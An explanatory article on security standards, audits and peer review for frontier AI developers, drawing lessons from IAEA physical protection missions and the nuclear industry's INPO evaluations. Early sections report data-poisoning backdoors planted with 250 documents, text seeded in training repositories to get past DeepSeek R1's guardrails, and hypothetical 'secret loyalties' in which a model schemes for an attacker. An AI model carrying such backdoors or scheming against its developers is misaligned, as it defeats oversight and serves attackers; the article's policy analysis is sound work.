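# Voluntary security standards and peer review for frontier AI developers

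## What AI developers must protect, and the ways to check that they do

Voluntary security standards and peer review are ways to raise and check the security of companies that no regulator supervises closely. These include most frontier AI developers, the companies that build AI models at or near the highest current capability. They hold assets that thieves, spies and saboteurs want, but no body yet sets binding, detailed security rules for most of them. Instead, there are published recommendations that no law obliges anyone to follow, and various arrangements, some working and some only proposed, for outsiders to examine how a company protects itself. The nuclear power, electricity and chemical industries built comparable arrangements earlier, in some cases backed by law.

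Security here means protection against deliberate acts such as theft and sabotage, while safety means protection against accidents and harmful behaviour by the AI system. The two overlap, since a thief can run a stolen model without its safety controls, but they require different expertise.

### What an attacker could take or alter

The most obvious target is a model's weights, the numbers it learns during training. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024), focuses on them because they concentrate the data, research and large amount of computing power that went into training. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. Someone who steals the weights avoids those costs and needs only some knowledge of the model's architecture and the hardware to run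 it. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a model this way would cost under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). These concerns don't apply to models whose weights the developer has already published.

Research secrets are harder to define. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), describes them as the techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Some of this knowledge is in training code, which can run to tens of thousands of lines, and some of it is an idea short enough to reveal in casual conversation. Stolen weights give the thief one finished model, while a stolen technique can help with every model the thief trains afterwards, provided the thief also has the chips, data and engineers to use it. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of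 language-model performance roughly every eight months.

Keeping training data secret matters less, because developers scrape much of it from public sources or buy it from aggregators. The larger worry is that someone could add malicious data to it. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers at the AI developer Anthropic used 250 malicious documents to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off. The same number was enough for models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Frontier models are much larger, so it is an extrapolation to say that a few hundred documents could poison a model of any size.

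Integrity means the absence of secret or unauthorised changes to a model or to what produced it, and poisoned data is one way to compromise it. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish sabotage, which makes a model perform worse, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Ordinary performance tests tend to reveal sabotage but may miss subversion. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and users could then get past the model's guardrails. This was an integrity failure, but it fell far short of the "secret loyalties" that worry Banerjee and Aarne most, in which a model schemes for an attacker without any trigger. They consider the models of early 2026 incapable of this.

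### Who the attackers are

RAND sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC), based on their resources rather than their motives. The figures describe what an attacker can spend on one operation against one target.

| Class | Comparable effort | Budget | Who falls into it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security skills, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists; untargeted attacks |
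| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers; skilled groups on low-priority targets |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, well-funded terrorists; also insiders |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year, with state resources | Up to $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
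| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, years of work, skills ahead of public knowledge | Up to $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states care about most |

Insiders are hard to place in RAND's classes of attackers. A disgruntled researcher has far less money than a criminal syndicate but may already have the access that the syndicate lacks. RAND groups the two because defending against either costs about the same, even though the measures overlap only partly. Human routes matter even more for research secrets. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted were most concerned about these routes, including bribery, extortion, planted job candidates and careless talk. Banerjee and Aarne add AI agents whose goals have diverged from those of the people who deployed them, a type of attacker that RAND's classes leave out.

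In the 2024 report, RAND counted 38 ways to get at model weights, ranging from exploiting unpatched software to an armed break-in. Strong defenses against one do not make up for weak defenses against another. Reviewers who inspect the network thoroughly but overlook staff vetting, or a forgotten second copy of the weights, can therefore judge a developer secure when its weights are easy to steal.

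### RAND's five security levels

RAND defined a security level for each class of attacker, from SL1 to SL5, with a benchmark list of the minimum measures a system at that level would have. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. RAND drew the lists from published guidance and interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies.

A system at SL1 can likely withstand amateurs. Typical controls are multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity at sign-in) and restricted access to sensitive files. Any modern cloud service provides much of this protection, and RAND considers it adequate only against trivial attackers.

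SL2 is meant to defend against professional but opportunistic attackers, who try many targets and move on. Developers keep the weights on servers, never on laptops, and outside reviewers test the defences. RAND describes the level as industry best practice applied everywhere. It does not cover insider threats, which RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system at this level.

At SL3 the attackers are criminal syndicates and insiders, and defenders must now assume that somebody already has access they should not have. Staff work with the weights only through a software interface that makes copying difficult, and sensitive operations need approval from more than one person.

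SL4 should withstand the standard operations of leading state agencies. The top countries can each run more than 100 such operations a year. Software assurances are no longer enough at the critical points, so hardware limits how fast data can leave the system holding the weights. Confidential computing protects the weights even while a processor is working on them.

SL5 is meant to withstand the few attacks that the most capable states give top priority. Outside production use, the weights are kept on a completely isolated network, nobody gets unsupervised access, and eight independent layers of security protect the weights, compared with four at SL4. In 2024 RAND wrote that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible" and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community.

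RAND's experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, argued over details of SL3, and split on the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about how many people may have access to the weights, with some insisting on a number in the low tens. Reviewers therefore have the least expert agreement to rely on when they assess defenses against the most dangerous attackers. RAND does not present the benchmarks as a complete standard or a compliance regime, and it does not say which level a given model needs.

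RAND's scale dates from 2024, and later work has extended it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues keep its definitions of attackers and levels, rename the original levels WSL1 to WSL5 (for weights), and add five "insight security levels", ISL1 to ISL5, for research secrets. The new levels rely on dividing people, documents and systems into compartments so that few insiders see the whole. Measures at ISL5 include travel restrictions and on-site living quarters. A developer might reasonably hold its weights at WSL4 and its research secrets at ISL2, so "reached SL4" is now ambiguous on its own. The first revision of a separate text, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, works towards a standard for AI data centres at RAND's top level. Integrity, meaning protection against tampering, has had less attention, and Banerjee and Aarne found no framework for it comparable to RAND's levels for theft.

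### Guidance, standards and the forms of review

Security controls protect nothing until a developer adopts them, and outsiders cannot tell whether it has until someone checks. The terms for these checks are often used loosely, but the checks differ in who examines the developer, what standard they apply, who sees the result, and what happens if the result is bad.

| Form | Who examines | Against what | Who sees the result | What follows from a bad one |
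|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Nobody, unless the developer checks itself | Published recommendations | The developer | Nothing formal |
| Standard | Nobody, until a law, contract or scheme adds a check | Stated criteria that a reviewer can test | Depends on the check | Depends on the law, contract or scheme |
| Advisory mission | Outside experts, at the host's invitation | Guidance and the experts' own judgement | The host, which may publish it | Recommendations, not a ruling |
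| Peer review | Practitioners from similar organisations | Good practice in the trade | Usually the host, sometimes its peers | Recommendations and pressure from peers |
| Third-party audit | An independent body | Stated criteria | The company's leadership, often with a summary for outsiders | An adverse conclusion that customers, insurers or regulators may act on |
| Certification | An assessor, with a body that grants the certificate | A standard | The public sees the certificate, rarely the findings | Refusal, suspension or withdrawal |

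Real arrangements often combine these forms. A peer review can use a standard's criteria, and a certificate is normally based on an audit. The term "outside assessor" covers anyone not employed by the developer who examines its systems or practices under any of these forms.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the most developed account of auditing for this industry. It distinguishes verification, which checks whether a specific claim is true, from evaluation, which measures or analyses the properties of a system or organisation. An audit, as the paper defines it, does both and depends on deep access to information that the company does not publish. The paper proposes giving the full report to the board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, and giving outsiders a summary or redacted version.

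An audit report is worth less the more the auditor had to rely on the company's word. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels to make that reliance visible. They describe the lowest as the peak of current practice and the upper two as not yet feasible. Only at the highest level could an auditor rule out material deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues advocate more auditing, and their paper has authors from several organisations that test AI systems for a living. The scale is still useful to readers who doubt the case for more auditing, because two reports titled "audit" may be based on completely different levels of access.

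### Testing a model and examining a company

A tester who spends a month trying and failing to make a model write malware learns something about the model's safeguards. But talking to the model cannot show whether an engineer could steal the weights, whether the logs would record the theft, or whether anybody reads the logs. To find out, an assessor needs access lists, records, interviews with staff and permission to attempt a break-in.

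Much of what passes for security testing in AI is of the first kind. According to Brundage and colleagues, most third-party assessments rely on public information and publicly accessible products. The British and American government institutes that test models before release have found problems that developers then fixed. That work is valuable, but it assesses the model rather than the organisation. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which an assessor examines one component and draws a conclusion about the whole organisation. Tests of public products would also miss the theft of a model that a company has never released.

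The term "red-teaming" adds to the confusion because it covers different kinds of tests. It means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, which can involve coaxing a chatbot into giving forbidden answers. In RAND's SL3 benchmark, it means having a well-funded outside team try to reach the weights and also test for insider threats.

Model testing and security work overlap. Tests of a model's capabilities help show how much protection its weights need, and several developers make this link in their pledges. Behavioural tests can also reveal tampering, though they may miss a backdoor that activates only in response to a trigger the testers don't know.

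### What working compliance regimes have in common

Even a thorough examination changes little if a company can ignore it. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) looked at how other US industries dealt with this problem. They say they compared seven compliance regimes, the whole arrangements that get an industry to follow a standard, but they list eight, including those for nuclear plants, chemical facilities, health records and payment cards. They also held 17 interviews between January and March 2025 with people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity, relatively few of whom worked at AI developers at the time.

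The study drew four elements from the comparison and found that regimes in which one was weak achieved less compliance. It acknowledges that public data on the covered companies' security was too limited to show which approach yields the best security, so the finding is about compliance, not security. Every case was an established regime, so the study has no comparison group of industries without one.

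A regime first needs someone with the authority, money and expertise to run it. A government, an industry body or both together can do this, but any of them can run short of resources. For example, the US health department's investigative staff for medical privacy shrank by 30 per cent between 2010 and 2023, falling to 60 people at one point, while breaches and complaints rose substantially.

The second element is a set of security requirements. Prescriptive rules specify exactly what a company must do, so compliance is easy to check, but a company can also comply on paper without thinking much about security. Outcome-based rules set a goal and let the company choose how to meet it. They suit varied sites better but require more skill from the company and more judgement from the reviewer. Some regimes set stricter requirements where the risk is higher, and several combine these approaches.

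The most concrete evidence concerns compliance verification, and it suggests that self-assessment is unreliable. The US Department of Defense at first let contractors attest to their own cybersecurity. In 2019, auditors examined a sample of contractors and found missing multifactor authentication and poor protection of sensitive information. The department now requires independent assessments of many contractors. Outside checks can also fail. Researchers who tested the scanning tools used for payment-card certification found that some missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses obtained certificates.

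Enforcement, the last element, works through penalties, withdrawal of a benefit such as a licence or contract, or publicity. Only some of these need a state. The payment-card industry wrote its own security standard and enforces it without a regulator, partly because merchants can hardly do without card payments. AI developers don't depend on a comparable shared network, so the pressure to accept reviews and act on the findings would have to come from elsewhere, such as insurance terms, customers' contracts, publicity or law.

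## Nuclear security: the IAEA's guidance and advisory missions

Nuclear security combines non-binding guidance, invited reviews and a treaty, so it is a good case for seeing what each adds. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation, writes the guidance and organises the reviews, which it calls International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS) missions. It cannot force a government to follow the guidance or accept a visit.

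IPPAS missions deal with theft and sabotage, while the IAEA's better-known safeguards inspectors check, under treaties, that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. A state, rather than a company, hosts each IPPAS mission. The visiting experts look at the government's laws and its regulator, and usually at one or more of the sites those laws cover.

### Who writes the guidance, and why it does not bind

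The IAEA publishes its security guidance as the Nuclear Security Series, which has four tiers. According to the IAEA's *International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS) Guidelines* (2014), the top tier, the Fundamentals, sets out the objective and essential elements of a state's security regime. The Recommendations list measures that states should take to achieve these. Implementing Guides describe ways to carry out those measures, and Technical Guidance covers particular subjects in detail.

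IAEA staff draft the guidance with experts from member states. The Nuclear Security Guidance Committee, whose members represent governments, reviews and approves the drafts, and all member states can comment before publication. The committee's 27th meeting drew 74 participants from 49 countries and five international organisations, according to the World Nuclear Transport Institute's *Chair's report* (2025). The committee was then revising four foundational documents, including the physical protection recommendations, whose current edition dates from 2011. Agreement among this many governments gives a text authority but takes a long time to reach.

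The IAEA's nuclear security guidance is not legally binding. It uses "should" where a treaty would use "shall", and it leaves responsibility for nuclear security with each state. Governments regard protecting their nuclear sites as a matter of national security and have not given the IAEA power to overrule them on it.

### What INFCIRC/225 recommends

The central text is the IAEA's recommendations on physical protection, usually known by their document number, INFCIRC/225. "Physical protection" is the nuclear term for guarding material and facilities against theft and sabotage. The fifth revision, now number 13 in the Nuclear Security Series, gives a state four objectives: prevent theft, find and recover anything stolen, prevent sabotage, and limit the radiological harm if sabotage succeeds.

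A state should pursue these objectives partly by deterring attackers and keeping sensitive information from them. If someone attacks anyway, the defence depends on detection, delay and response working together. Sensors and guards have to notice the intruder early, and barriers then have to delay the intruder until an armed force arrives.

The protection a site needs depends on the expected attacker. The state should base its requirements on a threat assessment or a "design basis threat", a description of the adversaries that a site must be able to withstand. RAND's attacker classes serve a similar purpose for AI developers, but a government can use intelligence from its own services to write a design basis threat and share it with operators in confidence.

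Protection also depends on what an attacker could take or damage. According to Case Lackner and Kara (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, Category I, the material most directly usable in an improvised bomb, begins at 2 kilograms of unirradiated plutonium or uranium-233, or 5 kilograms of uranium-235 enriched to at least 20 per cent. Sabotage has no common threshold because each state decides what level of radiological consequences is unacceptable. Where measures against theft and sabotage differ in strictness, INFCIRC/225 recommends applying the stricter ones.

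The document also recommends that states decide which jobs require a trustworthiness check, make sure that exercises test guards and response forces, and update the whole regime as threats and technology change. The 2011 revision was the first to cover computer security.

### Where binding force enters

The main treaty, the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, originally dealt mostly with material in international transport. States agreed in 2005 to extend it to nuclear facilities and to material in domestic use and storage, but this amendment did not take effect until May 2016. The amendment's four aims match the four objectives of INFCIRC/225 nearly word for word, so the treaty and the guidance differ only in legal force and detail.

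| Subject | What the amended Convention requires of its parties | What INFCIRC/225 recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Protection regime | Establish, implement and maintain an appropriate regime against theft and sabotage | Review and update it regularly as threats, technology and facilities change |
| Law and regulation | Maintain a legal framework with licensing, inspection and effective sanctions | Set the requirements from a threat assessment or design basis threat |
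| International transport | Remain responsible for the material until another state properly takes over | For Category I material, agree on responsibilities in writing and fix the handover point in advance |

Much of what the treaty requires depends on the meaning of "appropriate." The entries on law and transport come from its Fundamental Principles, which parties need to apply only as far as is reasonable and practicable. A state with no protection regime would clearly be in breach, but it would be much harder to show that a state with a weak one was.

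Operators are bound mainly through national law. The Convention requires each party to have a system of licences, inspections and sanctions, and a regulator can write the substance of INFCIRC/225 into the licence conditions. The operator must then comply, even though INFCIRC/225 is only advice to its government.

Agreements between countries can have the same effect. INFCIRC/225 advises a state, before it allows an international shipment, to consider whether the other countries involved are parties to the Convention. If they are not, the state can seek other assurances, such as a formal agreement that they will protect the shipment according to internationally accepted guidelines. Such an agreement turns non-binding guidance into a commitment between the governments that sign it. A supplier of nuclear material or equipment can put the same condition in its supply agreement, and a buyer with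 few other suppliers has good reason to accept. The supplier's leverage comes from the buyer's need, as it does with merchants and the payment-card standard.

None of this requires a state to host an IPPAS mission. A party to the Convention must protect its nuclear material, but it never has to invite outsiders to review how it does so.

### An IPPAS mission step by step

The IAEA set up its physical protection advisory service, IPPAS, in 1995, after a series of nuclear smuggling cases in the early 1990s. Bulgaria and Slovenia hosted the first missions in 1996. By September 2023 the IAEA had carried out 100 missions in 60 countries, according to its booklet *International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS)*. Pakistan hosted its first mission, the 112th overall, in autumn 2026, bringing the number of host countries to at least 61.

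A mission begins with a formal request from the host government. The IAEA then appoints one of its staff as technical officer and, with the host's consent, selects a team leader from a member state. Three to four months before the visit, the two travel to the country for a preparatory meeting, where they and the host agree on the scope, the facilities to visit and the people to interview. At least a month before the visit, the host sends its laws and regulations and an overview of its security regime, all in English. The IAEA also encourages hosts to assess themselves beforehand.

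The host chooses which of five modules a mission covers: the national security regime, nuclear facilities, transport, radioactive material such as medical and industrial sources, and computer security. In 2023 the IAEA was developing a sixth, on nuclear material accounting and control. The module on the national regime is the recommended starting point, and most hosts combine it with a review of a facility.

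The IAEA chooses experts whose skills match the modules, and the host approves each one. A mission usually has five to nine experts and lasts two weeks, according to *International Nuclear Security Peer Reviews* (Nilsson, Bernhard and Jorant, 2016). The team that visited the United States in early 2024 had nine members (IAEA, 2024). Experts from rival powers sometimes serve on the same team. An eight-person team in Bangladesh included both a Russian and an American, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

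During the visit, the experts read documents, interview officials and operators, and watch security measures in use at the site. The IAEA considers the interviews possibly the most important part and tells its teams not to treat them as interrogations. The team compares findings every day. Members write technical notes on their assigned areas, which the rest of the team reviews.

The IAEA describes the mission as a peer review, "not a regulatory inspection or an audit against set codes and standards". The team may criticise what it sees, but it accepts that countries can reach the same goal in different ways. It sorts its findings into three grades.

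| Grade | What it means | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | An improvement the state should make | The amended Convention, the code of conduct on radioactive sources, and the top two tiers of the Nuclear Security Series |
| Suggestion | A useful addition, or a better alternative to consider | International good practice and the two lower tiers |
| Good practice | An outstanding arrangement that other states could copy | Performance beyond current obligations and recommendations |

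Tying each grade to particular documents limits how far the experts can press their personal preferences. But even a recommendation based on the treaty is advisory, and the host country's authorities decide whether to act on it.

On the last day, the team leader presents a draft report, and the host has four weeks to comment. The final version follows about two months after the mission. The IAEA keeps one copy, gives the other to the host, and shows the report to nobody else without the host's permission. Before leaving the country, the technical officer collects any sensitive information the team gathered and destroys or returns it.

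After a mission, the host country can ask for help with training, drafting laws or upgrading a site's protection. It can also request a follow-up mission, which the IAEA recommends within three to five years. The follow-up team, ideally including experts from the original one, reviews the earlier recommendations and asks what the country has changed, how it has evaluated the changes and which difficulties remain.

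### What outsiders learn

Pakistan's mission shows how little the public usually learns about a mission. A former head of Morocco's nuclear regulator led the seven-person team, which included experts from China, Romania, Russia and Slovakia. They spent 12 days reviewing the country's laws and regulation and visited one facility, a Karachi power reactor that closed permanently in 2021 and still stores spent fuel. The IAEA announced that Pakistan had a "robust nuclear security regime" that was appropriately implemented "at the facility visited". It said the team had made recommendations and suggestions but did not disclose them.

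That statement was carefully limited, but news coverage can easily omit the limits. The headline of Rediff's *IAEA clean chit for Pakistan's nuclear weapons* (2026) gave a verdict that the mission had not given. The article describes a review of legislation and a visit to a civilian reactor, with nothing about weapons. The announcement also doesn't show how well Pakistan protects its operating reactors.

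Hosts can choose to reveal more. Nilsson and colleagues counted three countries that had done so by late 2016: the Netherlands, Hungary and Canada. All three published results about their national regulatory regimes, not about individual sites.

Hungary is also an example of the full review cycle. It first hosted a mission in 1997 and another from 26 May to 7 June 2013. A follow-up team later spent two weeks checking how Hungary had acted on the 2013 advice and found "commendable progress", World Nuclear News reported in *IAEA completes review of Hungarian nuclear security*. Because outside experts made this judgement, it is better evidence than Hungary's own account would have been. However, it is a judgement about whether Hungary had followed advice, and it doesn't measure whether the sites had become harder for an attacker to enter.

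### Do missions improve security?

The best evidence for the missions is that some hosts have changed their rules because of them. Petteri Tiippana, head of Finland's nuclear safety authority, wrote in the IAEA's booklet that his country was using the findings of its 2022 mission to renew its Nuclear Energy Act, which would turn voluntary advice into binding law. Finland had already hosted missions in 2009 and 2012, which suggests that it found them worthwhile.

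British officials were similarly positive. A team visited the Sellafield nuclear site and the port of Barrow in 2011, and a second team came in February 2016 to review how Britain had acted on the advice. Daily Energy Insider's *IAEA missions seek to improve nuclear security* quotes Robin Grimes, then chief scientific adviser to the Foreign Office, who said the missions were valuable because they brought in expertise and identified good practice to share.

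These are endorsements from satisfied hosts, some of them printed in the IAEA's own publicity. They show that governments find the missions useful and act on at least some of the advice, but not that theft or sabotage became less likely. Such attacks are too rare for a simple count to reveal an effect, and the countries that invite reviewers may already take security more seriously than others. Comparing break-in exercises at similar sites with and without missions would provide better evidence, but governments would have to reveal the results.

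A more basic limit, according to the guidelines, is that a team may lack the time, or access to the necessary secrets, to judge how effective a site's protection is. Those secrets include the design basis threat, how long the barriers would hold and how quickly the response force would arrive, which determine whether an intruder succeeds. The team therefore reviews the host's process for testing its defences. It can find that a country has a sound method for setting its design basis threat without learning what the threat is. A review that relies so much on the host's word would not rank high on the assurance scale that Brundage and colleagues propose for AI audits.

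The host's control over scope makes this worse. A government can keep its weakest facility off the itinerary, or leave out the computer security module if that is where its weaknesses are. The IAEA considers this flexibility a strength because countries' nuclear programmes differ so much. A country with only hospital and industrial sources, for example, does not need a reactor review. That is a good reason to let hosts leave out irrelevant modules, but it does not justify omitting any that apply to them.

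Confidentiality is harder to judge. A report that describes gaps in a fence or an alarm system would help an attacker, and hosts would probably show reviewers less if they expected the findings to appear in the press. Tiippana counted the chance to exchange information in confidence, "not available elsewhere", among the missions' main benefits. But Nilsson and colleagues, one of whom had run the IAEA's nuclear security office, pointed out that the secrecy covers far more than such details. Most findings about a country's laws and regulator are not sensitive, and Nilsson and colleagues argued that sharing these with the public and neighbouring countries would do no harm.

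Practice in nuclear safety supports their point. An outside team reviewed the IAEA's own safety regulator in 2024, and the team's recommendations became public. They included finalising procedures for authorisations and developing an inspection plan, as World Nuclear News' *IAEA is subject of an IRRS review mission for first time* reported. Such findings would be of little use to a thief trying to get past a guard.

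The IAEA has partly worked around the problem. In 2016 it set up a database of good practices from its missions, and its 2023 booklet lists 100 of them without details that could identify the hosts. One facility promptly disables the passes of staff who are on sick leave or whose contracts have ended. Another runs exercises against attackers stronger than those in its design basis threat and blames nobody for the outcome, so that operators and regulators can learn from failure. Other operators can copy such ideas at little cost. But the list contains only successes, so it doesn't show which weaknesses the teams find most often.

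Follow-up is optional too, and many hosts had not asked for it in the programme's first two decades. Of the 63 missions the IAEA had counted by November 2014, 15 were follow-ups. Some of the other 48 were too recent for a follow-up to be due. If no team returns, only the host knows whether it acted on the recommendations.

### Proposals for a more systematic review

In a paper published by the Stanley Center, an American policy organisation, Nilsson and colleagues proposed turning occasional missions into a regular system, with states adopting a policy of inviting a review every four to six years. Some governments had already jointly committed to wider use of IPPAS through the nuclear security summits that world leaders had held since 2010, but that commitment included no such timetable.

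The paper estimated how many missions a year a regular system would require. Some 56 countries had research or power reactors, and visiting each country every five years would mean about 11 missions a year. At least 100 countries had highly radioactive sources, and if a tenth of them asked for a review each year, that would add ten more. The total would be about 20 missions a year, compared with an average of 3.6 between 1996 and 2016.

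To keep the reviews manageable, the reviewers would concentrate on the national regime and visit facilities only for examples of how it worked in practice. National regulators would remain responsible for evaluating individual sites. This would bring in many more countries, but the outside experts would see less of each one, and a weak regulator's judgement of its own sites would go largely unchecked.

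Nilsson and colleagues found that the IAEA had far too few qualified experts to run more missions and no clear criteria for their qualifications. They proposed an internationally accepted certification scheme, with national training centres doing some of the teaching. The IAEA's 2023 booklet describes its team members as specially trained in the IPPAS process, which meets part of the criticism, though training does not amount to certification against published criteria. Nilsson and colleagues also called for a standard template that would let countries publish the substance of a review while withholding sensitive details.

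The expansion has not happened. The total rose from 74 missions in October 2016 to 112 in October 2026, or 3.8 a year, barely faster than before. The pandemic may explain part of the shortfall, but only 12 missions have followed the hundredth in 2023, about four a year. The IAEA can recommend regular reviews and train people to carry them out, but each mission still depends on a government requesting it.

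Nilsson and colleagues urged the companies and agencies that run nuclear sites to compare their security arrangements and exchange good practice directly, rather than leave everything to governments. Reactor operators were already doing this for safety.

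## Nuclear power: operators who review one another

US utilities began to review one another's reactors after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, in which part of a reactor core melted. Later that year they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit company that evaluates all US commercial nuclear plants. INPO has no legal power over the plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency, licenses them, inspects them for compliance with the law and can order them to shut down.

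### Why the utilities wanted to watch one another

President Carter appointed a commission to investigate the Three Mile Island accident, and its work helped persuade the industry to set up a body of its own. The utilities also acted out of self-interest, because the accident had halted nuclear development and hurt companies that had nothing to do with it. "The industry knows we sink or swim together," said Michael Morris, then chairman of the utility American Electric Power, in Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry*.

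The Price-Anderson Act of 1957, a federal law, also makes the companies share the cost of accidents that harm the public. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, plant owners currently buy $500 million of private liability insurance for each site. If claims exceed that, every company with a reactor licence pays a share of the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. The scheme covers 95 reactors, so these payments could total about $15 billion. A company with ten reactors could owe nearly $1.6 billion for an accident at another company's plant.

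Devanney, a blogger on nuclear power, argues that the utilities realized only after Three Mile Island that this law had made them one another's insurers. That may have been part of the motive, but the other utilities paid nothing under the scheme for the accident. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, well within the $140 million that the first layer then held. The loss of confidence in nuclear power did more damage. INPO still appeals to this shared risk when it talks to new companies that want to build reactors. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, told Gallier (2026) in *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* that a significant event at any plant, including a new company's, would create problems for the whole industry.

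### What happens in an evaluation

INPO evaluates each station about every two years against criteria it writes with the industry. The criteria describe excellent performance and often go beyond what the law requires. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) states that a team usually had 15 to 20 members. Reactor operators and specialists from other utilities joined INPO's staff, along with someone from the host company and a senior industry executive as an adviser.

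The team studies the plant's data before arriving. On site, its members watch people at work and, if the timing allows, observe a refuelling, a start-up or a shutdown. They also use a simulator to test how control room crews handle abnormal conditions and emergencies. For a single technical subject, such as corrosion or the main generator, INPO sends smaller specialist teams that typically spend a week preparing and a week at the station.

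When the evaluators find a serious gap, they write it up as an "area for improvement" and describe its causes. They also rate the whole plant from 1 (excellent) to 5, which INPO defines as a substantially reduced margin to nuclear safety. The rating began at a 1983 workshop for chief executives, where INPO gave each of them a private judgement of their own stations. Executives wanted to know more precisely how they compared with the standard, and INPO later turned the judgement into a number.

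At the end of an INPO review, the team presents its results to the utility's chief executive in person. It often adds impressions that are too subjective for the written report, so that the company can deal with a problem before it affects the plant. The company then commits to specific corrections, and later teams check whether they worked. INPO is stricter here than the IAEA's IPPAS missions, where the host chooses the subjects and may decline a follow-up.

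INPO has since moved some of this work off site. It describes the current system in its chapter of the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report for the Convention*, published in May 2026. Members send in operating data every month, and an INPO specialist monitors about six stations for early signs of decline. Full reviews now alternate with smaller visits by a basic team of four, and INPO adds more people where performance is weak. According to Gallier, just under 70 per cent of stations are in the category that gets the least attention, and INPO wants to raise this to 90 per cent by 2030. This frees experts for the weaker plants, but it also means that fewer outsiders visit the plants INPO believes are strong, and INPO could be wrong about them.

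INPO has a budget of about $110 million, mostly from members' dues, and a staff of about 375, including employees on loan from the industry. It expected the industry to lend it another 650 people for short assignments in 2025. These people see how other plants work before returning to their own, so both the reviewers and their hosts learn from the visits.

### What makes the advice hard to ignore

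A utility that ignores INPO can end up paying more for insurance. After Three Mile Island, the NRC began to require property insurance, now at least $1.06 billion per site, so that owners could afford to clean up after an accident. The only company that sells it is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which the industry collectively owns. NEIL receives copies of INPO's evaluation reports, and the results affect what members pay.

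INPO can also suspend a member. In 2007 it wrote that it had never needed to, but that suspension would limit a utility's ability to get insurance. Devanney goes further and says that a plant outside INPO would find insurance nearly impossible to get. Suspension by a private body could therefore threaten a member's right to operate, but only because the NRC requires the insurance.

Before it considers suspension, INPO takes its concerns to the company's chief executive and then, if necessary, to the board. Chief executives also put pressure on one another. They meet several times a year and must attend the meeting where they discuss plant evaluations. Those with poorly performing stations have to explain the problems and their plans to the others. Morris told Claims Journal that he always knew what was happening at his company's two nuclear units, but knew less about two of its coal-fired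 ones.

The same chief executives whose plants INPO grades sit on its board and approve its budget. An advisory council of outsiders offers a second opinion, but its advice is not binding. INPO relies on the executives' shared interest in avoiding an accident to outweigh each one's interest in a lenient grade.

The NRC's presence makes private criticism more useful, because a company can correct a weakness before it becomes a violation. INPO keeps its findings about individual plants confidential so that staff will speak frankly to reviewers. But if INPO learns that a company has broken a federal rule, it must make sure that someone reports this to the NRC. NRC employees may also observe evaluations if the utility agrees. For training, the NRC accepts accreditation by an independent board, which INPO supports, as a way to meet its rule.

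### Peach Bottom: two years of warnings

In 1987, the NRC shut down Peach Bottom, a two-reactor plant in Pennsylvania run by the Philadelphia Electric Company. In January 1988, INPO's president, Zack Pate, set out the history in a confidential letter to the chairman of a special committee of the company's board. The company forwarded the letter to the NRC at INPO's request (Austin, 1988).

| Date | INPO | NRC |
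|---|---|---|
| December 1984 | Found declining performance and raised concerns about supervision, accountability and "culture" | – |
| December 1985 to January 1986 | Returned early and rated the plant 5, the worst grade | – |
| April 1986 | Sent a small team to check progress; Pate met the two top executives privately | – |
| June 1986 | – | Criticised management in a formal assessment and imposed a $200,000 penalty |
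| October to November 1986 | Found some improvement and raised the rating to 4 | Its chairman met the chief executive privately |
| 31 March 1987 | – | Ordered the plant to shut down |
| September 1987 | Rated the plant 5 again | Rejected the company's claim that the problems were mainly at the plant |

INPO had identified the underlying problem 27 months before the shutdown. Its evaluators reported in 1984, and again a year later, that managers spent too little time watching daily work. Three Mile Island Alert, a campaign group, counts 431 shortfalls in the 1985 evaluation, 141 of them in staff performance. Pate wrote to the chief executive in January 1986 that standards at the station were "unacceptably low". The company's leaders were defensive at the meeting that followed.

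The NRC closed the plant after learning that control room operators had been sleeping on shift. Six General Electric engineers, whom the utility had hired to make the operators more professional, reported them after telling management without success. Witnesses later described operators playing video games and having rubber band fights in the control room, and said that on one occasion everyone there was asleep. Evaluators are unlikely to see such behavior on a scheduled visit. INPO's teams had noticed the lax supervision that allowed it, but INPO had raised the plant's rating less than five months before the shutdown.

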